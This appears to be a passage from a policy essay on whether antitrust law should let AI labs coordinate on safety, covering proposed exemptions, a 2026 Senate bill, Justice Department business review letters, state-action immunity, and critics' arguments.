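Felstead accepted in 2025 that joint testing and incident reports probably raise few serious antitrust problems. He still wanted the agencies to issue guidance, because uncertainty alone can deter companies. He supported an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, and a change to the joint research act that would allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers. Others, including two free-market research organizations, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) and the Mercatus Center, have asked the agencies for clearer rules on safety work.

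The law professor Zephyr Teachout made the strongest case against an exemption in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argued that companies don't need to collude to share safety information, and that a cartel could escape the pressure of lawsuits over dangerous products. Suppose three labs adopt a good safeguard and the fourth does not. Someone harmed by the fourth lab's model can cite the other three as evidence of what a careful company would do. If all four had agreed to leave the safeguard out, that person could not make the comparison. Her argument is stronger against protecting joint decisions than against guidance on technical warnings.

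Senators Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill with two House members on July 23, 2026. It would protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI, as well as the information sharing that press reports describe in the defense bill. The risks it covers include AI-assisted biological and cyber weapons, foreign theft of models, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. According to Just Security, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop the delay.

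A Just Security article calls abuse of the bill highly unlikely, though its writers work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors. Notifying the department is a much weaker check than the Attorney General's approval under section 708. The word "exclusively" could also cause trouble for honest labs, because a delay that protects the public may save them money too.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting officials weigh safety against competition at all, because the engineers' case may forbid it and officials could soon start weighing other social goals the same way. But neither guidance nor a business review letter would stop a private lawsuit such as Buist.

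The existing routes Miller pointed to offer different degrees of protection and oversight, but according to Just Security, these procedures are often too slow or too formal for urgent work. That is a serious problem when labs need to discuss a newly discovered jailbreak, but less so when they are discussing a shared test. The Justice Department made one route more usable when it announced on July 8, 2026 that it would restart business review letters, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026).

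*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The administration described the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and the Federal Trade Commission's chair questioned the labs' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But companies can have selfish reasons for pointing out a real legal problem. Better-structured talks would help with the first three items on the invented agenda, but they would not give the labs a defense for the fourth.

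Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long exempted private conduct from federal antitrust law if a state clearly chooses to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises the result. To exempt a joint delay, state officials would have to review the actual decision, including how long the labs would wait and why. Few states have staff who could do that, and a delay approved by one state would affect customers in all the others.
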